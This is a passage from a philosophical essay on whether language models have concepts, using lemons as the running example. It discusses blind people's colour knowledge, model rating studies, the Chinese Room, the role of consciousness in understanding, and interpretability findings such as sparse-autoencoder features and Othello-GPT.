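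In a review of the book, Machery (2026) questions whether Shea can say what belongs in the store. Thinking about cats may remind someone of poetry. If everything a concept can bring to mind belongs in its store, the store will contain nearly everything the person knows. But if only information *about cats* belongs, Shea has to explain what it takes for a motor routine, for example, to be about cats. The same difficulty affects anyone who wants to say exactly which sensory or motor information a machine needs to have the concept LEMON.

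### Essential to concepts, or only to ours?

In *Distinctively Human*, Fisher applies Shea's account to language models and concludes that they fail its test. Her example is someone deciding whether to plant lavender by her front door, who can imagine how it would look and how the bees would sound. ChatGPT can list the pros and cons, but it can't see, smell or pick lavender, so Fisher infers that it can't simulate doing so either.

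She adds that language models don't seem to have anything like a long-term memory for storing knowledge about lavender. This part of her case looks weaker. In the reversal experiments, models learned invented facts in training and could later repeat them without having them in the prompt, at least in the direction they had learned. Their weights must have stored those facts, even if the storage is unlike human memory.

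In *Author's Reply to Commentaries*, Shea agrees that current language models can't simulate situations as people do, but he does not draw Fisher's conclusion. He treats "concept" as a theoretical term that can be defined in several ways. A demanding definition would require everything he describes in people, including working memory, directed attention and the link to specialised systems. A less demanding one might require only the ability to combine representations freely, which young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals would meet. Meeting only the less demanding definition would not give a system the powerful kind of thinking that simulation makes possible.

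He recommends stating which features one means and what they explain. This seems right, and it turns part of the dispute into a question about what a system can do. If simulation explains how people predict when water will spill, then a machine without simulation should either get such predictions wrong or make them some other way, and testers can find out which.

Shea does not think it obvious that language models have no sensory representations. A model that has learned from text which colours resemble which may have a specialised representation of colour in which it could run simulations, even though it has never had a camera. He says it is a hard question, for both theory and experiment, whether this would count as sensory simulation. The same question has already come up about people born blind, who learn about colour without seeing it.

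### What people born blind know about colour

A blind cook can smell, squeeze and taste a lemon, so her concept LEMON has plenty of sensory material. Her concept YELLOW is a better test, since she can't detect colour with any of her senses.

Researchers have measured blind people's knowledge of colour in several ways, such as asking which colours are alike. According to *Current Perspectives on Abstract Concepts and Future Research Directions*, many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, and they can reason about what causes an object's colour. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that blind and sighted adults judge similarities among visual words like "sparkle" and "glimpse" in almost the same way, and that blind children use "look" and "see" appropriately.

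Another way is to ask about particular objects. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables very accurately, though a few did not. But the blind participants didn't use colour when they sorted fruit and vegetables into groups. A blind participant might know that lemons and bananas are both yellow but not group them together for that reason. In terms of conceptual spaces, she has the right value for hue but gives it almost no weight.

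Blind and sighted people share more knowledge of the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and of artefacts whose colour has a function, such as stop signs, than of the colours of other artefacts, according to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*. This may be because someone who can't see a stop sign can still work out why all stop signs should be the same colour, whereas there may be nothing to work out about the colour of a mug.

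Blind and sighted people also differ in their knowledge of animals. In research by Kim and colleagues, both groups agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), researchers asked people to convey words by silent gestures. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too big or awkward to handle, but about as often for things people hold in their hands. For "banana", people in both groups might mime peeling one, but sighted people were more likely to trace its shape as well. People also handle lemons, so one would expect blind and sighted people's knowledge of them to be fairly similar.

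Blind people share even some of sighted people's odd associations. Sighted people tend to say that lemons are fast rather than slow and that red is heavier than yellow. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age also judged red to be heavier, though less strongly. They may have learned this from language, and sight may account for the stronger effect in sighted people.

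A concept empiricist could reply that blind people understand colour through their other senses. John Locke wrote of a blind man who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes a brain-imaging experiment in which people compared colour words. In sighted people, activity in a colour-processing area of the visual cortex reflected how similar the colours were. In blind people, activity in language-related areas reflected this similarity. This suggests that blind people's knowledge of colour doesn't depend on translating it into sounds or textures.

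The same experiment is some evidence that sighted people's concepts of colours include sensory representations. But this may not be true of all concepts of visible things. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that when sighted people heard words for animals or for flashes of light, their early visual areas were no more active than at rest.

People don't need sight, then, to acquire a concept of yellow that supports accurate answers and sensible inferences. Someone who insists that blind people don't really know what yellow is because they have never experienced it is making a claim about experience, which doesn't explain any mistake blind people make about lemons. The findings leave open whether a mind with no senses could do as well. Blind people know from touch and hearing what it is for things to resemble one another, and perhaps they understand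 colour by analogy, but a text-only model has no senses on which to base such an analogy.

### How much of a lemon is in the text?

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of models with people on this point. It covers 18 kinds of rating, drawn from two existing collections of human ratings. In one, 829 people had rated 5,553 words on nine dimensions. The study used seven of these, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is, none of which concerns particular senses or movements. In the other, 3,500 people had rated words on how much they experience the thing through each of six senses (including sensations from inside the body) and through actions of five parts of the body. The study used these sensory and motor ratings for the 4,442 words found in both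 collections.

Xu and colleagues put the same questions to four models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro on both text and images. When asked the sensory and motor questions, the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked instead how much *human beings* experience each thing.

GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's ratings of words generally agreed with people's most on non-sensory dimensions, less on the senses and least on movement. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for pleasantness and for concreteness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm, where 1 would mean ranking all the words in the same order. GPT-3.5's correlation for pleasantness was 0.90.

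People disagree with one another too, so Xu and colleagues also compared how closely each model agreed with individual people and how closely people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Dimensions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sensory or motor (7) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Sensory (6) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
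| Motor (5) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that the results on movement may be poor because people seldom describe their movements in writing, or because knowledge of movement depends more heavily on having a body. If the only problem is that people rarely write about things like how they hold a lemon while grating it, a model could learn this from a large enough collection of detailed descriptions. If the knowledge depends on a body, more text won't help much.

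Images seem to have helped most on the dimensions most closely related to vision. Xu and colleagues used people's ratings to measure how closely each of the 18 dimensions was related to vision. The strength of that relation accounted for about 70% of the variation across dimensions in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and about 26% in how much Gemini improved on PaLM. Touch also benefited, presumably because one can often see that a thing is rough or soft.

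But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images, and the results for taste suggest that some of these matter. GPT-3.5's agreement with people about taste was 2.8 standard deviations below people's agreement with one another, while GPT-4's was close to the human level. Training on images is unlikely to explain this difference, because people's ratings for taste and vision were almost unrelated, and Gemini, which was also trained on images, fell five standard deviations below the human level.

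The questions also measure something limited. A model that answers that people experience lemons strongly through taste might still lack the information that they are sour. Because the questions were about human beings, a high score shows knowledge of human experience, the kind of knowledge the blind participants had about colour. The results therefore show how much information about sensory life a model can recover, but can't settle whether it needs senses of its own. Xu and colleagues tested no 2026 models. The most recent of their five, DeepSeek-V3, performed about as well as GPT-4.

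### Giving the machine eyes and hands

A multimodal model can apply the word "lemon" to a photograph, which a text-only model can't, but a correct answer doesn't always show that it is using the photograph. Asked the colour of the lemon in a picture, a model could reply "yellow" because lemons usually are. A tester can check by altering the object, for instance by dyeing the lemon blue or giving a slice only three segments. A model that still gives the usual colour or number has reported what lemons are generally like. This mistake would show that the link between the concept and what is in front of the camera is weak, even though providing that link was the reason for adding vision. It wouldn't show that the model lacks the concept LEMON, since people also overlook things they don't expect, such as misprints.

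Tests of affordances need similar care. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, the computer scientist Keyon Vafa describes asking a language model how to stack a marble, an inflatable beach ball, a stove pot and some grass so that the marble balances on top. Models get this right, though the question was presumably not in their training data, so they evidently have some knowledge of which objects can support others. But in Gibson's sense an affordance is relative to an agent's body, and a model that says lemons are easy to squeeze is describing what people can do with them. A robot with a weak gripper might correctly answer that it can't squeeze a lemon at all.

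Vafa and his colleagues also trained a model on street directions around Manhattan. It gave accurate routes 99% of the time, but when they reconstructed the map its answers implied, they found invented roads, diagonal streets and leaps across Central Park. The place cells Shea describes form a single structure that an animal can use for any route, and this model seems to have had nothing so coherent. The result shows that giving good directions is weak evidence of having such a structure. Because the model was built for one experiment, the result doesn't show that large multimodal models lack one.

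Robots that learn from images, language and movement together come closer to what Shea describes. He allows that a language model connected to a robotic controller might count as using sensorimotor knowledge. He also thinks it may be crucial to combine the contributions of different systems into one connected representation of a situation, so that what the camera picks up, what the gripper can do and what the recipe calls for can all affect one another. He doesn't know how close machines are to this.

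A defender of machines may complain that critics keep changing what they demand. They asked for vision, then for touch, and now that robots have both, they ask for something else. The complaint is fair against anyone who said cameras would be enough and changed their mind once machines had them. But Dreyfus was already asking for a body with needs in 1972, so it doesn't apply to him, though one could separately object that he takes human life as the standard.

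Cheryl Chen, a philosopher interviewed for the same article, says that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world" in a way that ChatGPT isn't. When someone says "It's raining", we assume that she has felt rain on her skin and perhaps been frustrated at forgetting an umbrella. This example combines several requirements that a machine could meet separately. A delivery robot could detect rain with a sensor, take shelter because water damages its circuits, and learn to leave earlier when clouds gather. It would then perceive rain, act on it and, in a modest sense, have something at stake. Most people would still hesitate to say that it had felt the rain or been frustrated. Likewise, a kitchen robot with an acid sensor could pick out the lemons, squeeze them and keep the juice away from the milk, but we could still ask whether anything tasted sour to it.

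## Does knowing what something is require consciousness?

Some philosophers would say that if nothing tasted sour to the kitchen robot, it wouldn't know what a lemon is, however well it cooked with one. The most famous argument they draw on is John Searle's, which was originally about computer programs. Searle tied it closely to consciousness mainly in later work.

### The Chinese Room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Given a story about a man who gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, the programs could answer that he hadn't eaten it. Some researchers claimed that these programs literally understood the stories.

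Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass out in response to those that come in, identifying them all by shape alone. The people outside see questions about stories involving hamburgers, and answers as good as a native speaker's, but Searle does not know that any of the symbols are about hamburgers.

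The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reconstructs the reasoning roughly like this:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs the program comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So running the right program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle accepts that machines can think, since he considers brains to be machines. He says that something made of different materials might also understand if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He denies only that a program could be enough by itself for understanding.

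In 1984 John Searle gave a more general argument than his Chinese room thought experiment. He argued that programs deal only with the form of symbols, that minds have thoughts with content, and that form alone can't produce content. David Chalmers answered with a parody. A recipe is only form, and form alone can't make anything crumbly, yet following the recipe produces a crumbly cake. Similarly, a running program is a physical process with effects of its own. The general argument therefore depends on the thought experiment to show that running a program produces no understanding.

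### Could something else in the room understand?

According to the *systems reply*, Searle is only one part of a larger system that includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger".

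Some critics reply that Searle's head would then contain two minds. David Cole points out that if someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers wouldn't be about Searle. If anyone there understands Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, so his not understanding it isn't evidence either way.

Searle complains that this begs the question, because the only reason to believe in a second mind is that the answers are good, and the two sides disagree about whether good answers are enough. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to know that the system understands. But Searle has to show that the system doesn't understand, and the fact that he himself doesn't understand is not enough to show that. Paul and Patricia Churchland similarly point out that no single neuron understands English, but the whole brain does.

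The Churchlands also doubt that we can trust our intuitions about the room. Someone who waves a magnet in a dark room sees no light, but only because the magnet moves far too slowly; light is still an electromagnetic wave. Searle's room is slow too. If he ran a language model with 100 billion weights by hand, at one multiplication or addition a second, each token would take him about 6,000 years. It is hard to have a reliable intuition about what such a process would understand.

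In the *robot reply*, critics concede that the program in the room doesn't understand, but say that it would if it controlled a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replies that the camera would only send him more symbols, and he wouldn't know where they came from. He also wouldn't know that some of the symbols he passed out moved the robot's arms.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong link between its symbols and the world, and that another link might work. Externalists can add that a thinker needn't know about the link, since Luke knew nothing about the chain of speakers that connected him to Peano.

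### Meaning that people lend to things

The word "lemons" on a shopping list means lemons because people use it that way. The shopper's thought that she needs lemons doesn't seem to depend on anyone's interpretation for its meaning. Philosophers call the list's meaning *derived* and the thought's meaning *original*.

Searle holds that computers have only derived meaning. Any meaning their symbols seem to have is "solely in the minds of those who program them and those who ...". He compares attributing meaning to computers with saying that an automatic door "knows" when to open, which people say because they built the door for their own purposes. According to Millière and Buckner, Emma Borg (2025) similarly thinks that a language model's sentences have ordinary meanings through deference to the community's usage, but that the model lacks original, underived meaning.

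On functional theories, a frog's internal state can be about flies without anyone interpreting it. If training gives a chatbot's states a similar function, their content doesn't depend on a reader either, even though people chose the training. To rule this out, Searle needs a reason to think original meaning must come from something other than function.

### Does the content of thought come from experience?

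Intentionality is the property of being about something. Defenders of *phenomenal intentionality* think it comes from conscious experience, which is "phenomenal" in that there is something it is like to have it. Terry Horgan, for example, wrote in 2013 that the real moral of the Chinese Room is that original meaning requires such experience. On this view, a system with no experiences couldn't have thoughts about lemons or anything else.

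The view that knowing what something is requires consciousness is appealing partly because experience seems to be about things without anyone assigning it a meaning. When a person sees something yellow and oval, she seems to be aware of yellow and of an oval shape without any such interpretation. By contrast, a frog's history doesn't settle whether its internal state when it sees a fly is about flies, food or small dark things.

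The view is harder to defend for lemons than for yellow. People on the imagined planet, where an unrelated tree bears fruit just like lemons, have exactly the experiences we have. If their thoughts are about a different fruit, something other than experience makes the difference. A defender can answer that experience supplies a basic content, such as "sour yellow fruit", and that the environment determines which fruit fits it. But then experience is at most part of what makes a thought be about lemons.

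### Believing and grasping

Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, argues that consciousness is needed to *grasp* a fact, but not to believe or know it. In one of his examples, Jane has smoked for fifteen years and knows all about the dangers. When a colleague who also smokes gets lung cancer, Jane learns nothing new about the risks, but she finally grasps them and quits. In another, a student knows that the Sun has about 1.3 million times the volume of the Earth. She grasps this better once she pictures a basketball next to an apple seed.

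An inferentialist might say that to grasp a fact is to be able to draw the right conclusions from it. Bourget has two main objections:

- **No measure of how much someone grasps.** Every fact has infinitely many consequences, and a finite brain can draw only finitely many of them. If grasping were a matter of the proportion one can draw, everyone would grasp zero per cent of everything.
- **Inference without grasping.** He can infer from the Sun's volume in cubic kilometres that it is bigger than his house and would make a bad tennis ball, but he doesn't feel that he grasps how big it is.

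The problem about proportions affects only theories that count every consequence. An inferentialist could count only the consequences that matter for some purpose, but would then have to say which ones. The Sun example is more persuasive, and McSweeney's *Why Mary Left Her Room* endorses Bourget's case that grasping is a matter of experience, not inference.

However, picturing the basketball may help because it passes the information to specialised systems that are good at comparing sizes. Imagining a tipped glass helps people predict a spill in a similar way. In people, this extra processing comes with a conscious image, so it's difficult to tell which of the two helps.

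Even if Bourget is right, a machine with no experiences could still know that lemons are sour. It just couldn't grasp that they are.

### Mary and the colour red

Bourget's clearest case comes from Frank Jackson, who in 1982 imagined a scientist called Mary. She has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned all the physical facts about colour and colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red for the first time, she seems to learn something. Jackson concluded that some facts aren't physical. Many of his opponents reply that she has only come to know an old fact in a new way.

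Either way, the story separates knowing what red *is* from knowing what red is *like*. Before she leaves, Mary can explain which things are red, what light they reflect and why tomatoes turn red as they ripen. She knows what red is by most people's standards, but she doesn't know what it's like to see it.

Not everyone would separate understanding from conscious experience. Knut Nordby, a vision scientist who saw no colours at all, wrote that his theoretical knowledge couldn't help him "understand the true nature of colours". He was right if the nature of red is the way it looks, but if it is a way of reflecting light, he understood it better than most people who can see it.

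This is less of a problem for lemons, because hardly anyone thinks that being a lemon consists in tasting a certain way. A baby who sucks a slice of lemon finds out what it tastes like without learning what it is. A botanist born without taste or smell could know exactly what a lemon is, though she would be missing something real, because she wouldn't know what people enjoy about lemonade.

Only a fairly small part of knowing what a lemon is therefore seems to require experience. That part includes the sour taste, the smell, the look of the yellow and the feel of the rind. One can know the rest without experience, including the lemon's ancestry, the acid in its juice, the tree it grows on and what the juice does to milk.

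Bourget's later *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding* gives a further reason to think so. He argues that people grasp a thought more fully the more of its components they can consciously experience, and he doubts that they can experience things like viruses or iPhones. They can experience an iPhone's shape, but not its being a genuine iPhone. As a rough guide, he suggests that people can experience the kinds of things their prehistoric ancestors often needed to think about.

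Being a citrus hybrid is presumably not one of them. On this account, a cook can grasp that the juice is sour, but even a botanist can't fully grasp what makes the fruit a lemon. So nobody would know what a lemon is if that required fully grasping its nature.

### Concepts at work without consciousness

A cook who is busy talking may reach for the lemon rather than the lime without consciously thinking about either. She is still using her concept LEMON. Block holds that thought, reasoning, memory and decision can occur unconsciously.

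Even when an experience accompanies a thought, it may not produce the thought. Daniel Tammet, who can recite thousands of digits of pi, says he sees colours that reveal the next digit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an unconscious calculation may produce both the digit and the colour.

Bourget partly answers this by saying that once Mary has seen red, she still grasps what it is like when she is asleep, because she would have the right conscious thoughts when she needed them. A defender of the consciousness requirement can likewise say that the cook only has to be *able* to think about lemons consciously. But the cook picked the right fruit without using that ability, so her success is no evidence that her concept depends on it. The defender could reply that her unconscious state is about lemons because she has that ability, but this restates the theory of phenomenal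 intentionality without giving an independent reason to believe it.

### How would anyone check?

In philosophy, a *zombie* is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. If understanding requires experience, a zombie cook doesn't understand the word "lemon", and no test of her behaviour could reveal this, because she says and does everything an ordinary cook does.

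Asking a machine whether it understands wouldn't help, because either answer could be a product of its training. When a contributor to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it understood English words, it said that it did. When asked about Searle's argument, it agreed that the argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension.

This makes the requirement of little use in disputed cases, but it doesn't show that the requirement is false, since there may be facts that nobody can check. Two people who disagree about whether the kitchen robot knows what a lemon is will probably also disagree about whether it is conscious, and nothing it does in the kitchen will settle whether it is. Whether the requirement begs the question is a separate issue.

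In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether they could pass for human in written conversation, and he considered the objection that a machine must be conscious to think. He replied that we can't be sure other people are conscious either, because nobody can feel what another person feels. We politely assume that others think instead of arguing about it, and he thought it would be unfair to demand more of a machine.

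Searle answers that he is asking what we attribute to other people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He thinks the Chinese Room shows that what we attribute must be more than producing the right answers. Turing's reply doesn't address this point because it is about evidence, and two cases can look the same from outside and still be different.

We also have more evidence that other people are conscious. Their brains are like ours, and most of them learned to call lemons sour after tasting one. A language model learned to describe sourness from what such people wrote, so its descriptions would probably be just as vivid if it tasted nothing. An alien who described sour fruit without having read any human writing would be a better candidate for consciousness, even if its body were very different from ours. Turing's reply is a good argument against rejecting a machine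 just because it is a machine, but it doesn't show that the same words are equally good evidence no matter who produces them.

### Would a conscious machine know what it was talking about?

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that being conscious would not be enough to make a language model's words mean anything to it. He imagines a person carefully copying Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and copies on purpose, and an Egyptologist could read the result, but the signs mean nothing to the copier.

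Searle's example already shows this, since the man in the room is conscious. Both cases show that a conscious being can produce meaningful signs without understanding them, but not that a conscious being could have no meanings of its own. The copier has thoughts about other things, such as his pen and his lunch, and a defender of phenomenal intentionality would say that his experience of the hieroglyphs is already about their shapes.

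The example does show that it matters what the experience is *of*. A conscious language model might, for instance, experience a faint flicker with every token but nothing related to fruit. Its consciousness would then contribute no more to its concept LEMON than the copier's awareness of his pen contributes to his knowledge of Egyptian.

Krzanowski thinks present language models lack commitment to how things are. On his view, a system has meanings of its own only if it has something like beliefs, which can be right or wrong *for the system itself*, and can in principle recognise its mistakes. He thinks models lack this because their training optimises probabilities, and he says that further training on human feedback only refines their output. He gives little argument for that last claim, and Coelho Mollo and Millière dispute it, arguing that such training can give a model's states the function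 of tracking the world.

That dispute doesn't depend on whether the model is conscious. Researchers can investigate it by looking inside a model for a representation of lemons.

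## What inside a neural network could count as a concept?

When a language model processes a sentence about lemonade, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. If the model has anything like the concept LEMON, it must lie in these activations and in the weights that produce them. No part of the model is labeled "lemon", so researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, who try to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, have developed several ways to look for the concept.

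### Finding a direction for lemons

Just as hue and sourness gave each fruit a position in a two-dimensional space, a layer's activations give each token a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers work from the hypothesis that a network represents things and properties as directions in this space. They call these directions *features*. The further a token lies along the lemon direction, the more strongly the network represents the text as related to lemons.

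Researchers who already know what they are looking for can train a *probe*. They collect activations from many passages about lemons and many about other things, and fit a simple classifier that computes

score = **w** · **x** + *b*,

where **x** is the list of activations, **w** is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A positive score counts as "lemon". Suppose there are only two activations, **w** is (2, −1) and *b* is −0.5. A passage about lemons at (0.8, 0.3) scores 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, and one about limes at (0.3, 0.6) scores 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.5. The weights **w** then give the lemon direction. But if all the other passages had been about tax law, the probe might have found a direction for fruit.

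Inspecting neurons one at a time seldom works, because networks seem to have more features than neurons. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain how this is possible. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. However, a strong signal along one of these directions also registers faintly along others. This interference does little harm if the overlapping features rarely come up in the same passage, as with lemons and quantum physics.

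To separate overlapping features without deciding in advance what to look for, researchers train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*. It learns a large dictionary of directions and tries to rebuild each list of activations as a sum:

activations ≈ constant + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

Each **d** is a direction in the dictionary, and each *f* is a strength of zero or more. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty that grows with the sum of the strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so a handful of features accounts for any one token. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

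### Information, use and error

Suppose the dictionary contains a feature that is active in passages about lemons. To find out whether it represents lemons, one can ask:

- Does it carry the information? It should be active whenever the text concerns lemons, however the text describes them, and inactive for limes.
- Does the network use it? If researchers turn the feature up or down, what the model outputs about lemons should change to match.
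- Does a wrong value lead to a mistake? If the feature is active when the fruit is a lime, the model should go on to treat the lime as a lemon, for instance by calling it yellow.

Carrying information is not enough to make an internal state a concept, just as it doesn't make tree rings concepts. Any network that predicts its data well will have internal states that correlate with whatever produced the data.

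In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) therefore argues that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active for instances of the concept and removing or altering it changes how the concept figures in the network's predictions. These conditions cover information and use but not error, which is harder to establish by experiment. Researchers can set a feature to a certain value and see what follows, but to call that value *wrong* they must already assume that the feature's function is to track lemons. Functional theories of representation, such as Coelho Mollo and Millière's, justify that assumption by appeal to the network's training.

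### The Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known feature, which represents a bridge, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. The autoencoders had dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

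One feature in the largest dictionary responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and this feature had the highest average activation in each language. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although they had built the dictionary from text alone.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to check that the feature was specific to the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude rated how well the bridge matched the text for about a thousand of the feature's activations, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Nearly all of the strongest activations were on references to the bridge. Some weaker ones were on references to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks.

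They then fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value. When asked about its physical form, Claude ordinarily says it doesn't have one. With the feature fixed, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour, towers and suspension cables. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the network uses the feature to produce its output, and that the feature doesn't just accompany mentions of the bridge.

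A feature never reaches ten times its maximum in ordinary use, however, so the experiment shows what the feature can do more clearly than what it normally does. Other experiments in the same study come closer to showing what features normally do. In one, Templeton and colleagues gave the model the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and switched off the active features one at a time. The features for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and his team, the Lakers, mattered most for the correct answer, Sacramento. When the correct answer was instead the team's biggest rival, the features for California and Los Angeles hardly mattered.

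One would expect this if the model worked from the player to the team, the state and its capital. The California feature was only the 97th most active in the prompt, so a feature can matter a good deal without being among the most active. Templeton and colleagues admit that they chose a somewhat favourable example.

The clearest case of error involves a feature for addition, which was active when a computer program added numbers. The researchers fixed this feature at five times its maximum and gave the model a short program that multiplied 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and explained that the program returned the sum of the two numbers. This mistake is more informative than Claude's claim to be a bridge, because it is limited to what the feature is supposed to represent.

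### What the bridge experiment doesn't show

Templeton and colleagues had difficulty measuring how reliably a feature responds when its subject comes up. Testing a Golden Gate Bridge feature on the first sentence of an encyclopaedia article about the bridge, in several languages, doesn't show that the feature would respond to a passing mention of fog on the orange towers.

It would also help to find a case where the feature leads to a mistake without researchers intervening. Lisbon has a red suspension bridge that looks a lot like the Golden Gate. If a photograph of it strongly activated the feature and the model then placed the photograph in San Francisco, that would be an ordinary misidentification. If the model named the Lisbon bridge correctly despite the strong activation, the feature would matter less than it seems to.

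The experiment also doesn't settle what the feature represents. Butlin thought that GPT-3 represented words and not things, and one could similarly say that this feature represents *talk about* the bridge, not the bridge itself. Turning it up would produce more talk about the bridge on either reading. The feature's response to photographs is evidence against the view that it represents particular words, but a defender of Butlin could say that it tracks a topic that comes up in both text and pictures.

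The claim to *be* the bridge is also odd, since someone who can't stop thinking about the Golden Gate Bridge doesn't conclude that she is the bridge. At that strength, the feature brings the bridge into every answer, whatever the question. An active lemon feature provides at most the concept LEMON. To think that the fruit on the left is a lemon, a thinker also needs some way of applying that concept to the fruit and not to the bowl, the table or herself.

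### From features to facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz start from the view, common among epistemologists, that understanding something means grasping how things are connected. They distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models:

- **Conceptual understanding:** a feature connects the many ways in which one thing or property can turn up.
- **State-of-the-world understanding:** links between features reflect facts, and the model may also keep track of facts as they change.
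- **Principled understanding:** a compact procedure, called a circuit, produces answers that the model would otherwise have had to memorise one by one.

At the conceptual tier, a model would treat the word "lemon", the Spanish "limón" and a photograph of a lemon as representing the same thing. State-of-the-world understanding would include linking lemons to citric acid and registering that the last lemon has gone into the stew. With principled understanding, the model would have one general procedure that correctly predicts what any acid does to milk, including lemon juice, vinegar and an unfamiliar acidic drink.

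Calling the lowest tier understanding may seem generous. A library gives every book about lemons the same catalogue number, whatever its language, and this doesn't require the catalogue to understand anything. Beckmann and Queloz can answer that the network uses its feature to produce relevant outputs. They also point out that when the cat feature is active, later parts of the network can add features for "mammal" and "furriness". This strengthens their case, but it also makes the case depend largely on connections to other features, so their criterion is closer to the inferential one than it first appears.

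The network can store facts in a similar way. A layer's weights can turn the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge into an output that points partly towards "in San Francisco" and partly towards "opened in 1937". This links the bridge to the city but doesn't guarantee a link from the city back to the bridge, which may partly explain why models in the reversal experiments could answer questions about a fact in one order but not the reverse.

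### Learning to add on a clock

The best example for the principled tier comes from a very small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, and on a 113-hour clock, 55 + 71 is 13. The network first memorised the sums in its training set and did badly on new ones. After around 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

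The researchers found that the network had learned to treat each number as an angle, so that 113 steps make a full circle. It combined the angles using identities from trigonometry, such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

A full turn of the dial leads back to the start, so sums that go past the top wrap around automatically. On a single dial, the numbers next to the right answer score almost as well as the answer itself. The network therefore did the same sum on several dials turning at different speeds, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

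Nanda and colleagues disabled parts of the network to measure how well it did with only its memorised answers to sums or only the general method. It had both for a while before training removed the memorised answers.

Beckmann and Queloz think large language models also run very different mechanisms side by side. Some repeat fragments of training text or exploit common word sequences, while others use features and circuits, and the simpler ones remain after the more sophisticated ones form. They see this as an important difference from human cognition. A correct answer about lemons may therefore reveal little about the model's concept LEMON. A model could complete "when life gives you" from memory, and use its lemon feature only when someone asks why the milk has curdled.

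### A board inside a network

Othello-GPT shows both what a network can represent and how inconsistently it may use that representation. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained this small language model on records of the board game Othello. The records listed only moves, such as "E3" and "D3", and included neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Each move can flip several discs to the other colour, so the records don't directly show which player holds which square. The model's moves were still almost always legal, even in games with an opening that was missing from its training data.

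Simple probes failed to detect black and white discs. More complex ones recovered the state of the squares with an error rate as low as 1.7%, but a complex probe may compute part of the answer itself. Nanda and colleagues then found that simple probes succeeded when they classified discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. When researchers changed the model's internal state for a square, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

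This case satisfies all three tests unusually well. The probes show that the model has the information, and the altered moves show that the model uses it. Errors are easier to identify here than with lemons, because the rules of Othello determine what is on every square. An altered state misrepresents the actual game and leads to an illegal move.

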